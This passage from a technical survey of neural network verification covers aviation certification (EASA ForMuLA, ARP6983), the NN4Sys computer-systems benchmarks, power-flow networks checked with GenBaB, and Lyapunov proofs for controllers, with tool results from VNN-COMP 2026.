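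Checking such a requirement directly is impractical with hundreds of inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 regions for a network with five inputs, but about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ for one with 400. The researchers therefore replaced each global property with a set of local ones, each centred on a point in the test dataset.

Kirov and colleagues then tried to prove the local properties using abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation, and next used simulation to search for counterexamples. A property stays undecided if neither step succeeds. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable.

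The 2026 results largely remove the difficulty in the second stage of this plan, at least for properties like those in the benchmark, because complete tools now prove or disprove them in seconds. The step from global to local properties remains a problem. If the test data contain no windows from flights in extreme cold, for instance, no local proof covers such a flight. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the experiments that would support this step and a mathematical bound on the error it introduces. Faster verifiers can check more points in the same time, but they do not provide that bound.

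### The ForMuLA project

Collins also studied the bearing estimator with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the European Union. Their joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), appeared in April 2023. Formal methods are mathematical proof techniques applied to software and hardware, and they include neural network verification.

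According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the demonstrations produced concrete evidence that formal and statistical methods can help check the quality of the data and the model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Darren Cofer, who works at Collins and co-wrote the Kirov study, adds in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that the data checks were statistical and that the property checks covered stability, robustness and monotonicity.

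EASA named scale as the main obstacle. It concluded that the tools needed further development before engineers could use them on machine learning applications, and that high-dimensional models needed more research. Three years later, seven tools can handle the networks that Collins submitted to the competition, so the main obstacle for this estimator is now the breadth of the property rather than the size of the network. Scale may still be the main obstacle for networks that process camera images, which have far more inputs.

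EASA also wanted the project to identify formal methods that could serve as a means of compliance, an accepted way for a manufacturer to show that it has met a certification objective. ForMuLA describes opportunities to use formal methods in this way but recommends no specific tool.

### What certification asks for

Existing aviation software standards rely heavily on two checks that work poorly for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and they trace each part of the code back to a requirement. Cofer points out that tests can easily reach 100% coverage of a neural network without revealing unintended behaviour. Individual weights also cannot be traced to requirements, because training rather than a designer sets their values.

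EASA's answer is a process called learning assurance. Ordinary development follows a V shape, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and checking the result, which makes a W. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the agency's concept papers as the basis for its guidance on approving machine learning. Those papers set objectives, but in several areas researchers still had to find efficient and practicable ways to meet them. EASA set up the MLEAP project to recommend methods and tools, and ForMuLA was one of the project's inputs.

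The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The document has the designations ARP6983 and ED-324. In the 2023 draft that Cofer outlines, developers must verify a trained model in three respects:

- Generalization concerns new inputs that lie between the training points.
- Stability concerns small disturbances around the training points.
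- Robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the engineers designed the system.

The 62 instances mostly concern stability, which the competition calls "robustness" and which is only one of the three demands. An if-then property could address the boundary of the domain if its ranges extended that far. For generalization, Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents another Collins method, which aims to replace the usual statistical bounds on error with mathematical guarantees.

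The draft also separates the trained model from the program that runs on the aircraft. Developers must show that the finished program preserves the properties they verified in the model and that it works on the actual hardware. A proof from the competition covers only the model file, so developers must still show both.

Researchers outside Collins are nevertheless interested in local proofs. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from the defence company Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used the verifier Marabou to check local robustness in networks that detect faults aboard satellites. They chose formal verification because such a system must be extremely reliable.

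Formal verification is one option in these plans and is not always necessary. Cofer proposes to begin with two kinds of system. The first has a low impact if it fails, and black-box testing could provide most of the evidence. The second has a small network with a few well-defined inputs. It could in principle qualify for even the most critical functions if the developer justifies the absence of unintended behaviour, using formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data.

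ACAS Xu resembles the second kind. The bearing estimator has hundreds of inputs, so the first route is easier for it, and Cofer's proposal does not require a proof there. Collins also suggests that pilots could use such estimates to check the state of components during a flight. Errors could then have more serious consequences, which would make formal evidence more valuable.

For now, maintenance on the ground is the more limited use. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that operators can receive credit for health monitoring towards their maintenance programme, but only for tasks that do not affect safety. An aviation authority oversees the validation of the algorithms. In November 2026, the rules for assuring the analytics were still unfinished.

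The same study proposes obtaining the properties from the model's structure. Its model is a decision tree with gradual transitions between branches, structured so that the estimate is monotonic under stated conditions. An engineer would then have a general argument instead of thousands of local checks. The study ran no solver and claims no completed proof, but it argues that proofs are possible for this class of model, unlike for an unconstrained network with a million parameters. The competition results weaken that contrast for local properties, because tools have proved some of them on much larger networks. The contrast remains reasonable for global properties of networks with hundreds of inputs.

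*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* also lists the expectations that maintenance rules set for such a model: a defined operational domain, a way to detect inputs outside it, a map of where performance degrades, and explanations that maintenance staff can use. The Collins properties address none of these directly. A verifier could help map degraded performance by showing where a stability requirement fails, but engineers would first have to define the domain and decide how much error a maintenance schedule can tolerate.

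## Computer systems: database indexes, query estimates and video streaming

Databases, operating systems and video players constantly make small predictions, such as where a record lies on a disk or how fast a connection will be in the next few seconds. Researchers have proposed using neural networks for many of these tasks. The NN4Sys benchmark ("neural networks for computer systems") covers three of them: finding a record in a database, estimating how many rows a query will return, and choosing the resolution of streamed video. The α,β-CROWN team, which also competes on the benchmark, proposed it with researchers at Northeastern University.

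*NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger suite that the benchmark comes from. It reports that such networks perform better on average than the components they replace, but that few systems use them, largely because developers cannot tell what a network has learned. A bad answer rarely endangers anyone, but it can make a database miss a record or run slowly.

The table combines the number of networks in 2026 with the sizes that Lin and colleagues give.

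| Use | Networks | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 2 | 33,000 and 66,000 | 1 |
| Query size (cardinality) | 4 | 103,000 to 25 million | 154, or 308 for two copies |
| Video resolution (bitrate) | 5 | 103,000 to 527,000 | 48, or 96 for two copies |

### Finding a record

A database keeps its records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and an index gives the position of each key. The classic index is the B-tree, a branching structure that the database follows step by step. A learned index replaces it with a network that predicts the position from the key, which can be faster and take less memory. The prediction is usually a little off, so the database searches a short stretch around it. If the error is large enough to put the record outside that stretch, the search misses it.

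For keys already in the database, this is easy to prevent without a proof. The first learned index was tested on every stored key and used B-trees wherever the trained network was inaccurate. That check does not cover keys that are not stored, and the network could predict any position for them. Such keys matter when a user asks for a range, such as all orders between 100 and 500 euros, and no order costs exactly 100. If the prediction for 100 is far off, the database starts reading in the wrong place and may leave out orders.

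He, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, therefore require a bounded error for every key, stored or not. If Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁ are neighbouring stored keys, P gives their true positions and F is the network, the property is:

for all k between Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁: P(Kᵢ) − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ P(Kᵢ₊₁) + ε.

Suppose the keys 500 and 560 are neighbours at positions 1,000 and 1,001, and ε is 50. The network must then predict a position between 950 and 1,051 for every key from 500 to 560.

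The stretches between neighbouring keys leave no gaps, so proofs for all of them would cover every possible key between the smallest and the largest, much more than the Collins properties cover. This is feasible because the index has only one input. It requires many proofs, however, since the benchmark's database has 150,000 keys and each pair of neighbours needs its own statement. A single instance can bundle many such statements, but Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the 150,000 the 2026 instances include.

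Lin and colleagues suggest proving that the network is monotonic, meaning that its prediction never falls as the key rises. F(k) would then lie between F(Kᵢ) and F(Kᵢ₊₁). An ordinary test of the stored keys shows that those two predictions are within ε of the true positions, so F(k) would meet the bound as well. If the network is monotonic, one proof of this could replace the 150,000 separate proofs.

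A proof of bounded error also applies only to the database as it was at the time of the proof. If a company then adds 1,000 records with low keys, every later record moves by 1,000 positions, and the old bounds no longer describe where those records are.

### Estimating the size of a query result

Before a database runs a complicated query, a component called the optimizer chooses the order in which to combine the tables. The best order depends on how many rows each step will produce, a number known as the cardinality. If the optimizer estimates 10 rows for a step that produces 10 million, it may choose a very slow plan, though the query will still return the correct answer.

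The benchmark uses a design called MSCN, which has separate two-layer networks for the tables, the joins between them and the conditions in the query. A final two-layer network turns their combined output into an estimate. Most of the inputs are binary and indicate, for example, whether a query uses a certain table. According to He and colleagues, fewer than ten inputs can sensibly vary within a property.

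Their 2022 work proposed five requirements for the estimate:

- It is at most the number of rows in the data.
- It is at least 0.
- It does not rise when the user adds a condition.
- It does not fall when the user widens a range, for example from "before 2015" to "before 2020".
- For a cutoff year between 2015 and 2020, it lies between the true row counts for those two years.

Like the index property, the last requirement uses known values at both ends of a range to limit the prediction in between. To write it, an engineer has to run both queries and count the rows. The requirement on wider ranges only compares two predictions, so it needs no true counts. A proof of it therefore stays valid when the data change, as long as nobody retrains the network.

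### Turning monotonicity into one network

For a network f, monotonicity has this form:

for all x and x′: if every value in x is at least as large as in x′, then f(x) ≥ f(x′).

Because VNN-LIB 1.0 could not compare two runs directly, the NN4Sys team placed two identical copies of the network side by side, gave each its own inputs and added a last step that subtracts one output from the other. To a verifier, the result is a single network D with twice as many inputs:

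D(q₁, q₂) = F(q₁) − F(q₂)

Let the two queries differ only in their cutoff year. The property is then an ordinary limit on one output:

if cutoff₁ ≤ 2015 ≤ cutoff₂, then D(q₁, q₂) ≤ 0.

The property uses 2015 as a dividing year because version 1.0 could give each input its own range but could not express a relation between two inputs, such as cutoff₁ ≤ cutoff₂. This makes the property weaker than full monotonicity. For instance, it does not compare cutoffs of 2010 and 2012, because both are before 2015. Comparing them would require another property with a dividing year between them. Each copy also has its own inputs for the rest of the query, and separate ranges cannot keep those inputs equal while they vary. The simplest solution is to give them fixed values, but then each proof covers only one type of query.

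As with the Collins monotonicity properties, the bounds cannot be loose, because when both cutoffs are 2015 the difference is exactly 0, which is the limit.

In their 2024 tests, Lin and colleagues found that monotonicity usually took longer to verify than bounded error. With α,β-CROWN, the average time on the small cardinality network was 12.3 seconds for bounded error and 35.1 seconds for monotonicity. On the small bitrate network, the averages were 5.0 and 6.8 seconds. Monotonicity was faster on the large cardinality network, taking 125 seconds compared with 150 for bounded error.

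### Choosing the resolution of a video

A streaming service cuts each video into short chunks and stores every chunk at several resolutions. The player chooses a resolution for the next chunk based on observations such as recent download speeds. A high resolution on a slow connection makes the video stall, while a low one on a fast connection makes the picture worse than it needs to be. In the learned version, a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) makes this choice.

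The properties require the player not to pick the worst resolution when download conditions are good or the best when they are bad. Monotonicity also requires that better conditions lead to an equal or better resolution. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learned player could choose the worst bitrate on a good connection.

These requirements are reasonable but not absolute. Lin and colleagues call many of their properties "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey" and consider how to design good ones an open question. For example, a viewer might not mind a single video chunk at lower resolution, though a missing record would be a problem for a database user.

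The properties also concern one decision at a time, but a viewer's experience depends on a series of decisions, because each choice affects how much video the player has in reserve for the next one. The competition's version of NN4Sys has no property that covers a series of decisions. The full NN4SysBench suite includes one for a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. After several steps of good conditions, the network should eventually raise its sending rate. Lin and colleagues expressed this by chaining copies of the network so that each copy's output becomes part of the next copy's input.

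### One network in place of a tree

The original learned index is a tree of small networks. The first network selects a second-stage network, which predicts the position. Each second-stage network learns only a small part of the data, so the tree takes much less computation to train than a single network of the same accuracy.

Verifiers could not handle this choice, so in 2021 the benchmark's proposers merged the tree into one large network by adding neurons that imitated the choice. He et al. report that these neurons made verification numerically unstable, probably because the choice is a sudden jump and the output of a ReLU network is continuous. Such a network can approximate a jump only with a very steep slope, which requires very large weights that magnify rounding errors.

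From 2022, the team instead trained one new network to do the work of the whole tree. It comes in two sizes, with four or six layers of 128 neurons. The training methods came from Ouroboros, a system described in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*. It alternates between training and verification until the network satisfies its properties.

A proof about this replacement does not apply to the original tree. The two have different weights and compute different functions, so one can meet the error bound while the other breaks it. Lin and colleagues likewise note that a violation found in their retrained networks need not exist in the original system.

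They do expect the replacement to be about as difficult to verify as the original. This is doubtful for the learned index, because the replacement removes the step that verifiers could not handle. That step can also cause errors that the single network avoids because it does not divide the data. If the first network is slightly wrong near the border between two parts of the data, it sends a key to a second-stage network that was not trained on that part, and the predicted position can jump.

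The proofs are more useful to someone willing to deploy the single network. They show that a network can learn 150,000 keys well enough to satisfy error bounds that a verifier can prove. But the keys come from an artificial statistical distribution, not a real database, and the extra training removes part of the reason to use a learned index.

It may now be possible to verify the original tree in pieces. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a property to involve several networks, so an engineer could write one property for each second-stage network, requiring its prediction to lie within the error bound whenever the first network selects it. Since the index has one input, each problem should be fairly small. The 2026 benchmark still uses the single network.

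### Which use causes the failures

The benchmark's content has changed over the years, so simple comparisons between editions are misleading. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describe only the index and cardinality networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) adds bitrate, and Kaulen and colleagues list the same three uses for 2025.

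The proposers' own tests give some idea of how hard the tasks were earlier. In 2022, He and colleagues checked up to 800 index statements at a time with α,β-CROWN, and the time grew in proportion to the number of statements. In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with Marabou, with a limit of 180 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN averaged 5 to 9 seconds on the bitrate tasks, 3 to 93 seconds on the index tasks, and 12 to 150 seconds on the cardinality tasks. Marabou was faster on some small networks but verified none of the cardinality tasks, partly because it did not support all the operations in the networks.

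In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances. Ladner and colleagues number the instances without labelling them by use, but the run times fall into three blocks. The middle block of 24 is almost certainly the index, because the times alternate between a faster and a slower network and nnenum, a tool for ReLU networks, solved 22 of these instances and no others. The quick first block of 105 and the slow last block of 65 match the bitrate and cardinality tasks in the 2024 tests. On that reading, the proofs divide as follows:

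| Tool | Bitrate (105) | Index (24) | Cardinality (65) | All (194) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 105 | 24 | 65 | 194 (100%) |
| Vibecheck | 105 | 24 | 55 | 184 (94.8%) |
| PyRAT | 105 | 24 | 34 | 163 (84.0%) |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 22 | 64 | 121 (62.4%) |
| N2V | 35 | 2 | 0 | 37 (19.1%) |
| NNV | 7 | 24 | 0 | 31 (16.0%) |
| SuperSimple | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 (13.4%) |
| nnenum | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 (11.3%) |

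Vibecheck and PyRAT fail only on cardinality instances, and all of these failures are in the last 34 instances, which probably use the larger networks. The final 15 get steadily harder, with α,β-CROWN's time rising from 18.8 to 75 seconds and NeuralSAT's from 37.5 to 148. Vibecheck's time rises from 132 to 291 seconds before it fails on the last seven. It very likely ran out of time, so a longer limit might have let it solve them.

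Tools sometimes fail on instances that are easy to prove. Vibecheck missed one cardinality instance that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved in less than 9 seconds. NeuralSAT proved the first 35 bitrate instances in about 5 seconds each but none of the other 70. PyRAT needed only about 1.6 seconds for each of those 70 and α,β-CROWN about 5, though only the top three tools proved any of them. A gradual increase in difficulty would not produce such a sharp break in NeuralSAT's results. NeuralSAT may not support some operation in those networks, or it may run out of memory.

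The index is the easiest of the three uses to verify. Four tools, including NNV, proved all 24 instances. NNV came sixth on the benchmark as a whole and took 3.2 seconds on the last index instance. The network has a single input, so even a thorough analysis of it stays small. An engineer could check a learned index of this kind with several independent tools, but would depend mainly on α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT for a large cardinality network.

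### A benchmark without violations

All 194 NN4Sys instances are proved and none is violated. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a tool can find an error, and a program that answered "proved" every time without analyzing the network would get a perfect score. No tool supplied a valid counterexample, so a false proof would have gone undetected. The only penalty on the benchmark went to Agate, an early prototype with a bug in its counterexample files.

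Most of the proofs are more credible because more than one tool produced them. At least two tools proved 193 of the instances, and only α,β-CROWN proved the remaining one. Only NeuralSAT confirmed the proofs for the last seven cardinality instances, and elsewhere in the competition it gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The lack of violations also makes the networks look better than they are. In 2022, He and colleagues generated 87,248 cardinality properties from the training and test queries of an earlier learned estimator and checked them on small and large networks. At most half of the properties held in each of the four groups tested. The proposers can choose the proportion of true and false properties, and the 2026 set contains only true ones. An engineer who trains a similar estimator in the usual way should expect many violations and would have to retrain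 the network before every property could be proved.

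## Power grids: checking predicted power flows

Power grid operators regularly have to decide how much each generator should produce. Finding the cheapest plan that meets demand without overloading any equipment is called the alternating current optimal power flow (AC-OPF) problem. The ml4acopf benchmark checks neural networks that predict the solution. Most of the requirements come from physics and the equipment's ratings, whereas engineers had to judge which requirements were reasonable for aircraft maintenance and computer systems.

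Engineers describe a grid as buses joined by lines. A bus is a junction, such as a substation, where generators, consumers and lines meet. The voltage at each bus swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. Its magnitude is the size of the swing, and its angle is the timing of the swing relative to a reference bus. Active power does useful work and flows mainly because of differences in angle between buses. Reactive power moves back and forth without doing net work, but the grid needs it to keep voltages steady.

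Exact AC-OPF is slow to solve because the equations are nonlinear, and an algorithm can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not necessarily the best overall. Wind and solar power add to the computation because operators have to consider many possible conditions. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network can evaluate thousands of operating points in the time of one conventional optimization. *PGLearn*, which presents a toolkit for training such networks, adds that operators often solve the problem on the same grid or a very similar one, with only demand and renewable generation changing. That repetition suits machine learning, but a small prediction error can still overload a line.

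### Four kinds of limit

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed the benchmark. Its properties cover four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Power balance | Generation minus demand at each bus equals the power leaving on its lines |
| Thermal limits | The flow on each line stays within the line's capacity |
| Generation bounds | Each generator's active and reactive output stays within its range |
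| Voltage bounds | The voltage magnitude at each bus stays within its range |

A network's predictions almost never balance power exactly, so the properties ask whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance. The proposers' instructions, AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023), give this example for active power:

for all permitted loads and every bus i: |imbalance at i| ≤ max(0.001, 1% of the demand at i).

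A bus with a demand of 50 megawatts could therefore be out by 0.5 megawatts. There is a matching condition for reactive power.

The smallest grid in the benchmark has 14 buses, five generators, 11 loads and 20 lines. Its neural network has 22 inputs, the active and reactive demand at each load, and 186 outputs. Of the outputs, 38 describe the predicted solution, which consists of two values for each generator and the voltage magnitude and angle at each bus. The other 148 give the flows on the lines, the amounts by which they exceed their limits, and the imbalance at each bus.

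### The grid's equations as part of the network

For a plain line between buses 1 and 2, the active power that leaves bus 1 is:

p₁₂ = g·v₁² − v₁·v₂·(g·cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + b·sin(θ₁ − θ₂))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the voltage magnitudes, θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles, and g and b are constants that describe the line. To check power balance at bus 1, the tool has to add the flows on all lines connected to that bus and compare the total with generation minus demand.

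VNN-LIB 1.0 had no sines or cosines, so the proposers attached the violation calculations to the end of the network. The first part of the network predicts the solution using only matrix multiplication and ReLU. The second part calculates the violations using squares, products, sines, cosines and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The property file then only has to set limits on the outputs.

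This arrangement makes the properties more meaningful than a comparison with stored answers. A proof covers the predicted plan's effect on the modelled grid and does not require knowing the optimal plan for every load in the range. The proof applies only to one grid layout, because the file that the tool checks includes the line constants.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* introduced the benchmark, and its design has stayed the same since. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0 can handle nonlinear operations, so a future version of the benchmark might move at least part of the check into the property file. A verifier would still have to find bounds for the same functions.

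### Why curves are harder than ReLU

A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so it adds no further error once a tool splits it there. A product or a sine stays curved however often the tool splits it.

If a line has g = 0 and b = −10, and the angles are fixed so that 10·sin(θ₁ − θ₂) = 1, the flow is v₁·v₂. Suppose a change t in the load, between −0.1 and 0.1, makes the network raise one voltage and lower the other by the same amount, so that v₁ = 1 + t and v₂ = 1 − t. The property to verify is that the flow never exceeds 1.005.

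The true flow is 1 − t², which is at most 1, so the property holds. A tool that only knows the two ranges gets an upper bound of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. A linear bound is much better. Since (v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1) is at most 0.01 in these ranges, the tool can use:

v₁·v₂ ≤ v₁ + v₂ − 0.99

The two voltages always add up to 2, so the flow is at most 1.01. This bound is still slightly too high, so the tool has to split.

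When t lies between 0 and 0.1, v₁ is at least 1 and v₂ is at most 1. The product (v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1) is then never positive, so v₁·v₂ ≤ v₁ + v₂ − 1 = 1. The other half works the same way, which completes the proof. Some error remains inside each half. At t = 0.05, for example, the flow is 0.9975 but the bound is 1. More splits shrink this error but never remove it, so a tool is guaranteed to finish a proof only if the property holds by some margin.

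For sines, it also matters where the range is split. When the angle difference is between 0 and 0.4 radians (23 degrees), a straight line between the two ends of the curve is a valid lower bound, at most 0.0041 below the sine. Splitting the range in the middle reduces the largest gap to 0.0005 in the left half but only to 0.0015 in the right half, because a sine is almost straight near 0 and bends more toward 0.4. Splitting near 0.23 leaves less error overall.

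### Splitting curved functions: GenBaB

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, a method for making these choices that is now part of α,β-CROWN. Like ordinary branch-and-bound, GenBaB tries linear bounds first and splits the problem only if they fail, but it can split the range of any value that feeds a nonlinear function.

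GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. For many possible ranges, it looks for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on both sides of the split. A single value can be the input to several functions that curve in different places. An angle difference, for example, goes into both a sine and a cosine, and the cosine bends most near 0, where the sine is almost straight. GenBaB therefore adds up the areas for all the functions that a split would affect.

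GenBaB also has to choose which of many values to split, and computing full new bounds for every option would take too long. During the first attempt, it saves linear bounds on each candidate value in terms of the network's inputs. It then uses these to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on the 23 instances of the 2023 benchmark and describe it as the first to support this problem. An attack found a counterexample to one instance, which left 22 to prove:

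| Method | Proved, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds without splitting | 16 |
| Splitting ReLUs only, older selection rule | 18 |
| Splitting ReLUs only, GenBaB's selection rule | 21 |
| Splitting all nonlinear functions | 22 |

The better selection rule added three proofs, and splitting the curved functions added only one more. The load ranges in ml4acopf are probably narrow enough that the power-flow equations are close to linear within most of them. The curves matter far more in some other networks, such as a small image classifier that used sines in place of ReLUs, where GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 out of 100.

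### Results in 2026

The 2026 set has 69 instances with an average time limit of 600 seconds. It combines 23 properties with nine networks, which have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters. As 69 is three times 23, the benchmark apparently tests each property on three versions of a network: the original and two in which simpler, piecewise linear functions replace the curved ones. A proof for a simplified version applies to the grid only if someone has bounded the error that the simplification introduces.

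| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 68 (98.6%) |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 66 (95.7%) |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 48 (69.6%) |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 40 (58.0%) |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 19 (27.5%) |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 17 (24.6%) |
| N2V | 13 | 3 | 16 (23.2%) |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 | 3 (4.3%) |

Ladner and colleagues do not list which instances belong to which grid or version. But α,β-CROWN left only one instance undecided, so it decided all, or all but one, of the instances with the largest grid or the original curved functions. The other tools left more instances undecided, and these could come mostly from one grid or version.

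The times for α,β-CROWN fall into distinct groups:

| Time | Instances |
|---|---|
| Under 0.6 s | 6, all violations |
| 1.8 to 4 s | 49 |
| 8 to 22 s | 7 |
| 69 to 100 s | 4 |
| 271 and 308 s | 2 |
| Undecided | 1 |

More than two thirds of the instances took a few seconds, and the slowest proof used only about half the time limit. The difficulty also depends on the tool. Vibecheck needed 14 seconds for the proof that took α,β-CROWN 308 seconds, but it failed on two instances that α,β-CROWN proved in 72 and 100 seconds, so an engineer would benefit from running both.

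Running both tools also provides a check on the answers. Vibecheck confirmed 60 of the 62 proofs, and the other two come only from α,β-CROWN. The tools agreed much more here than on the comparison of two ACAS Xu networks, where one tool was well ahead of the rest. No tool decided the last instance, so its property could be true but need more splitting to prove, or it could have a violation that every attack missed.

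### What the tolerances mean

Each property starts from a set of loads for which a feasible AC-OPF solution exists, then lets every load vary by a certain percentage. The proposers concede that these changes do not exactly match physical laws. In a real grid, demand in neighbouring towns tends to rise and fall together as the weather and time of day change. The benchmark lets the loads vary independently, so some counterexamples may combine loads that would never occur together. A small range around one set of loads also leaves out the much larger swing in demand between night and early evening.

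The tolerances also need caution. The proposers adjusted the load ranges and the permitted violations by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. A proof then shows that the worst violation stays below a limit chosen partly because the attack could not exceed it, whereas an operator would want a limit based on what the equipment can withstand.

The attack was also a weak filter, missing six violations that three tools found. α,β-CROWN found all six, each in under 0.6 seconds, and was the only tool to find three of them. A grid company that tested its neural network only with a simple attack could easily miss such violations.

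None of the four constraints concerns cost. A neural network could keep every line and generator within its limits while predicting a needlessly expensive plan, even though optimal power flow is meant to minimize cost. Verifying that a plan is close to the cheapest would require a bound on how far each prediction is from the optimum, and the optimum is hard to compute.

Instead of relying on a proof, operators can also check each prediction with an ordinary program that puts the numbers into the power-flow equations and measures the violations almost instantly. If the violations are too large, the operator can run a conventional solver. Operators can also use the prediction only as the solver's starting point, so that a poor prediction slows the solver but does not affect safety. A proof in advance is most useful when there is no time for a fallback, or when an operator needs to know how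 often one might be necessary.

### Larger grids

The largest network in the benchmark has 402 inputs, two for each of 201 loads. This matches a standard test grid with 300 buses. Real transmission grids are much larger. MINLPLib, a public library of optimization problems, includes AC-OPF instances whose names indicate between 1,354 and 13,659 buses. The largest instance models the European high-voltage network and has about 45 times as many buses as the test grid.

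Research outside the competition has gradually moved towards that scale. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes that an early method for finding the worst-case performance of AC-OPF networks took up to five hours on small power systems. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) studied the related question of how large the error can be when a network imitates the power-flow equations. They replaced the exact problem with an easier one that never underestimates the error, then added constraints step by step to tighten the estimate. On grids with 14 to 200 buses, their guarantees were often far tighter than those from the general-purpose solver Gurobi.

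In 2025, Giraud and colleagues reported the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC-OPF networks, using grids of 57 to 793 buses. They seek guarantees over a network's whole input domain, not just the small range around one set of loads that ml4acopf covers. Such a guarantee can be a strict upper limit on the size of a violation, so complete verification does not necessarily mean that every constraint always holds.

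Much of the progress comes from designing networks that are easier to verify. Giraud and colleagues compare two designs. One predicts generator settings and leaves the rest of the grid's state to a conventional power-flow solver. This guarantees exact power balance if the solver succeeds. However, the solver repeats its steps until it converges, so there is no fixed calculation through which to propagate bounds.

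The other design predicts the voltages at all buses. It describes each voltage by two coordinates, vʳ and vⁱ, instead of a magnitude and an angle. The currents are then linear functions of the voltages, and the active power injected at a bus is:

p = vʳ·iʳ + vⁱ·iⁱ

Here iʳ and iⁱ are the coordinates of the current. This form removes the sines and cosines but still contains products. To check one line, the tool needs only four of the network's outputs, the voltage coordinates at the line's two ends.

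This second design has more outputs, which loosens the bounds, and its predictions no longer balance power exactly. A generator can absorb the difference at its own bus, but a bus with only consumers has nothing to absorb it. Giraud and colleagues accept a total imbalance of up to 1% across the grid. They also report the average error at each bus, because a surplus at one bus can offset a shortage at another in the total.

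For both designs, training minimizes worst-case violations, estimated using bound propagation, as well as average error. This differs from the competition, where tools cannot change the networks they are given. It suggests that a company planning to verify its network should consider verification before training starts.

Even a 793-bus grid is far smaller than a continental one. The ml4acopf properties also do not cover the loss of any single line or generator, which operators normally require a grid to withstand. Each lost line changes the power-flow equations, so even the 14-bus grid would need 20 further sets of equations, one for each line.

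## Neural controllers: stability, safety certificates and cruise control

A controller measures the state of a machine, chooses an action and repeats this many times a second. Each action affects the next measurement, so small errors can build up until a drone tips over or a car gets too close to the one ahead. Engineers therefore want guarantees about behaviour over time, for example that a drone returns to a steady hover or that a car never enters a dangerous state.

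Three of the 2026 benchmarks come from such control tasks: LSNC-ReLU (a small drone), cersyve (a collection of standard tasks) and adaptive cruise control. The fourth controller benchmark, on aircraft taxiing, only compares a network's output with a simpler model at a single moment.

The competition's tools check only a single pass through a network, but an engineer can use a suitable function of the state to reduce a claim about all future time to a check on one step.

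### One step instead of a whole flight

Let x be the state of the machine, measured as a deviation from the target state, and let π be the controller. The dynamics f give the state one time step later:

x⁺ = f(x, π(x))

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. It has to meet two conditions:

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x in the region except 0

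If V and the dynamics are continuous, the state approaches the target as long as it stays in a bounded region where these conditions hold. Engineers usually choose a sublevel set as the region, meaning all states with V(x) below some number c. Since V falls at every step, the state cannot leave this set as long as it stays inside the box of states that the tool has checked.

In a one-dimensional example, a deviation x grows by 20% at each step unless the controller's action u corrects it:

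x⁺ = 1.2x + u
u = −0.8·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x)

This controller is a small ReLU network that corrects a positive deviation x more strongly than a negative one. The next state is 0.4x when x is positive and 0.7x when negative. Let V(x) = |x|, which a ReLU network can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). V falls by 60% per step when x is positive and by 30% when it is negative, so the deviation shrinks towards 0 from any starting point.

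To verify this, an engineer combines the controller, the dynamics and two copies of V into one network that computes D(x) = V(x⁺) − V(x). The verifier then checks whether D(x) < 0 for every permitted x.

The proof becomes harder close to the target. The largest value of D is −0.3|x|, which approaches 0 as x does, so even a slightly loose bound fails there. A common solution is to leave a small region around the target out of the proof. For states with V between 0.1 and 1, D is at most −0.03, so V drops to 0.1 or less within 30 steps. The engineer then needs to show separately that the state cannot leave the inner region once it enters.

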